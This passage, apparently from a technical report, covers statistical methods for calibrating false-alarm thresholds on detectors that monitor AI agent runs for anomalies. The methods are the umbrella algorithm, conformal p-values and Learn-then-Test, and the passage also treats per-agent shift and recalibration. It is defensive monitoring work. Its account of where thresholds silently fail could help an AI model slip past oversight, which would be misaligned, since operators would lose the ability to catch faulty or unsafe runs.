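where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. With 275 runs and both values at 5%, r is 7, so the threshold is the eighth-highest score. For a 1% target, even r = 0 isn't safe, because that would take 299 runs.

This calculation uses only normal runs, so a small human-checked set with few anomalies is enough. For the same reason, the method doesn't guarantee any level of recall. A detector with random scores would also stay within a 5% false-alarm rate, but would catch only about 5% of the anomalies.

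The method assumes that the calibration runs are all normal and are independent draws from the same source as future normal runs. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that ignoring label errors makes the false-alarm rate much lower than the target, which lowers recall. Suppose 100 supposedly normal runs include eight anomalies with the highest scores. A threshold that flags the top five would flag no normal runs and miss three anomalies. The paper offers adjusted versions of the algorithm for known and unknown label-error rates.

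OpenClawBench's automatic labels would probably cause the opposite problem, a threshold that is too low. People found no anomalies among the 255 Gold-300 runs that the labelling model had marked normal, so little would push the threshold too high. But the runs marked normal exclude the suspicious-looking normal runs that the model flagged by mistake, and leaving those out would lower the threshold. An adjustment meant to correct a threshold that is too high could make this worse.

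### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value tells how unusual a new run's score is compared with the scores of n normal calibration runs:

p = (1 + number of calibration runs with a score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm when p is at most α. If the new run is normal and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 runs, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α. The scores can be on any scale and need no interpretation. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) contrasts this guarantee with ordinary score thresholds, whose false-alarm rate usually becomes clear only after deployment.

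The guarantee is weaker than the Neyman–Pearson one because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 275 normal runs and α = 5%, a new run triggers an alarm if at most 12 calibration runs score at least as high. For any one calibration set, the true false-alarm rate has about a 38% chance of exceeding 5%. With the umbrella algorithm's limit of seven runs, that chance is about 3%.

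Schirmer and colleagues compared the same two kinds of guarantee for live monitoring. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. They chose the threshold so that the false-alarm rate would meet the target either on average or with high probability. On maths solutions, both versions met their targets, and the on-average version caught more errors, as expected with a less cautious threshold. Both raised their alarms about halfway through the wrong solutions. More complicated monitors based on sequential tests caught more errors, but later.

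They recommend the high-probability version when a single violation has serious consequences and there is enough calibration data. Few operators with one agent will be reassured by a guarantee that holds only on average over hypothetical calibration sets, so the high-probability version seems a better default when there are enough runs. For a 1% target, though, the umbrella algorithm needs 299 normal runs, while conformal p-values work with as few as 99.

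Conformal p-values can also limit the share of alarms that are false, which is closer to what a reviewer cares about. *GridAnchor* (2026) applies this idea to the claims that AI agents make while running an energy grid. It uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tests a batch of p-values together. To keep the average share of false alarms below 10%, the procedure flags k of m runs only if each of those k runs has a p-value of at most 0.1 × k/m.

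This is difficult with a small calibration set, because the lowest possible p-value with 275 normal runs is 1/276. The procedure can't raise any alarms unless at least 3.6% of the batch reaches that value. If only 1% of runs are anomalous, at most about 1.4% of a large batch will reach it, even if the detector ranks every anomaly above every normal run, so the procedure would usually raise no alarms. At that base rate, a perfect detector would need about 900 normal calibration runs for the procedure to be useful.

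Robotics researchers have applied conformal methods to entire runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates a monitor on complete successful runs, which limits the chance of any false alarm during a new successful run. Calibrating on separate steps wouldn't give this guarantee, because the steps in a run depend on each other. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) also calibrates on successful runs but lets the threshold vary over the course of a run. For software agents, success is a poor substitute for a human check, because many successful runs have faulty processes.

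### Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test is useful when an operator wants to try several thresholds on the same runs, or to limit something other than the false-alarm rate. The operator lists the candidate thresholds in advance. For each one, a statistical test calculates how likely results this good would be if the threshold's true error rate were above the target. The operator can then choose any threshold that passes the test.

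Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck, so the method has to correct for this. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that splits the accepted risk of passing a bad threshold equally among 20 candidates. With 275 normal runs, a 5% target and 95% confidence, this correction lowers the maximum number of false alarms a passing threshold can have from seven to four.

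Messoudi and Mansar use a less conservative correction. They fix the order of the candidate thresholds in advance, test each at the full risk level and stop at the first failure. For false alarms, the natural order is from the strictest threshold to the most lenient, and the limit stays at seven.

| Method, with 275 normal runs and a 5% target | False alarms allowed in calibration | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
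| Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm | 7 | The chosen threshold meets the target, with 95% confidence |
| Conformal p-values | 12 | The false-alarm rate meets the target on average over calibration sets |
| Learn-then-Test, 20 thresholds in any order | 4 | All approved thresholds meet the target, with 95% confidence |
| Learn-then-Test, thresholds in a fixed order | 7 | All approved thresholds meet the target, with 95% confidence |

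An operator could also use Learn-then-Test on all 600 human-checked runs from the earlier example without splitting them. With about 550 normal runs, the limit would be about 18 false alarms, or 3.3%, compared with 2.5% when half the runs are set aside. That allows a lower threshold and somewhat better recall. But no untouched runs remain for measuring recall, and the method's guarantee covers only the false-alarm rate.

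Messoudi and Mansar's test on ATBench and five other datasets is the closest published test to monitoring software agents. They set a target for the maximum share of passed items that were unsafe, or that were relevant when the items were documents a system might discard. A naive policy treated the scores as probabilities and set the threshold equal to the target, so for a 15% target it passed everything with a score below 0.15. It exceeded the target in about half of the settings. Learn-then-Test, with an accepted 10% risk of exceeding the target, did so in 7.8%. That figure is encouraging but isn't a direct test of the 10% guarantee, because many settings share data and the test results vary by chance.

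Learn-then-Test can also return no threshold. The system then has to take the cautious action every time, which for a safety filter means blocking everything. This result is useful if there are too few data to justify any threshold, but an operator should decide beforehand how to respond to it.

This error rate suits ATBench, where almost half of the runs are unsafe, but it is less useful when anomalies are rare. If 8% of runs are anomalous, passing every run meets a 10% target without any detector. An operator in that position could set a much lower target, or limit the false-alarm rate and report recall separately.

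A similar guarantee can help decide when an automatic judge should leave a run to people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets a language-model judge give a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a threshold set using human-labelled examples. The limit on wrong verdicts applies only to cases the judge decides, so it is easy to meet if the judge abstains on most of the difficult ones.

### Do runs stay alike?

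All of these guarantees depend on future runs resembling the calibration runs. OpenClawBench offers a partial check, because its six agents worked on tasks from the same source. Their automatic anomaly rates range from about 8% to about 20%. The fine-tuned detector's F1 is 0.81 on runs by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but it falls to its lowest value, about 0.64, on runs by DeepSeek-R1, which has the highest anomaly rate.

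A higher base rate usually makes a high F1 easier, so the low score on DeepSeek-R1's runs needs another explanation. If the detector caught 81% of the labelled anomalies for both agents, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 18% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3% for Qwen. If its false-alarm rate were 7.3% for both, its recall would have to be about 60% for DeepSeek-R1 and nearly 100% for Qwen. Either way, the detector performs very differently on the two agents, at least when scored against the automatic labels.

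A threshold that keeps the overall false-alarm rate within a target can therefore still let one agent's rate exceed it. A change in the agents' shares of the runs could then break the guarantee even if no agent changed. Assuming equal recall, raising DeepSeek-R1's share from about a sixth to a half would raise the overall false-alarm rate from 7.3% to about 12%.

Calibrating the threshold separately for each agent would solve this, but people would have to check many more runs. Gold-300 has only 50 runs per agent. Even if all 50 were normal and the detector flagged none of them, operators could conclude only that the false-alarm rate for that agent is below about 6%. They could start with the agents that handle the most traffic or have the most dangerous tools.

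The held-out test was more favourable. Leaving GPT-OSS-20B out of training lowered F1 on its runs only from 0.793 to 0.767, which could be due to chance. A detector can apparently handle an unfamiliar agent model when the tasks, log format and labelling guide stay the same. But the test covered only one agent and measured the detector's verdicts, so it doesn't show whether a threshold chosen on five agents would give the same false-alarm rate on a sixth.

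A larger change can make a threshold useless. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, calibrated language models to classify network traffic from one dataset and ran them on traffic from another. Each model returned a set of plausible labels meant to contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. On the new traffic, the sets never contained the correct label, even in a case where the model's single best guess was right 78% of the time. High accuracy after a change therefore doesn't prove that an old threshold still works.

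An operator could notice this failure without any human labels, because between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, meaning that no label's score fell within the range seen in calibration. Similarly, if the scores of a detector for agent runs suddenly moved outside their usual range, that could warn an operator of a failure.

### When to recalibrate

A new agent model, system prompt or set of tools is a reason to check the threshold before relying on it, because each can change what normal runs look like. Any change to the detector is also a reason to check, even if it seems minor. For example, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 gave somewhat different results on Gold-300 when Liu and colleagues ran it on different software. If the operator changes the definition of an anomaly, the old human labels need checking too, since some may now be wrong.

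Between such changes, the share of flagged runs is a warning sign that takes little effort to track. A sudden rise could come from more anomalies or more false alarms, and people have to read some of the runs to tell which. Automatically adjusting the threshold to keep the share constant would be a mistake, because it would hide a real increase in anomalies. The detector can also get worse while the share stays steady, if recall falls as false alarms rise.

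A small monthly human check can catch a large rise in the false-alarm rate. Suppose the rate was 2% at calibration, and each month people read enough random runs to find 59 normal ones. The operator recalibrates if four or more of the 59 triggered alarms. If the rate were still 2%, this would happen in about 3% of months. If it had risen to 15%, the check would catch the increase 98% of the time. Smaller increases could go unnoticed for several months. A sample of this size would also usually contain only about five anomalies, too few to show whether recall had fallen.
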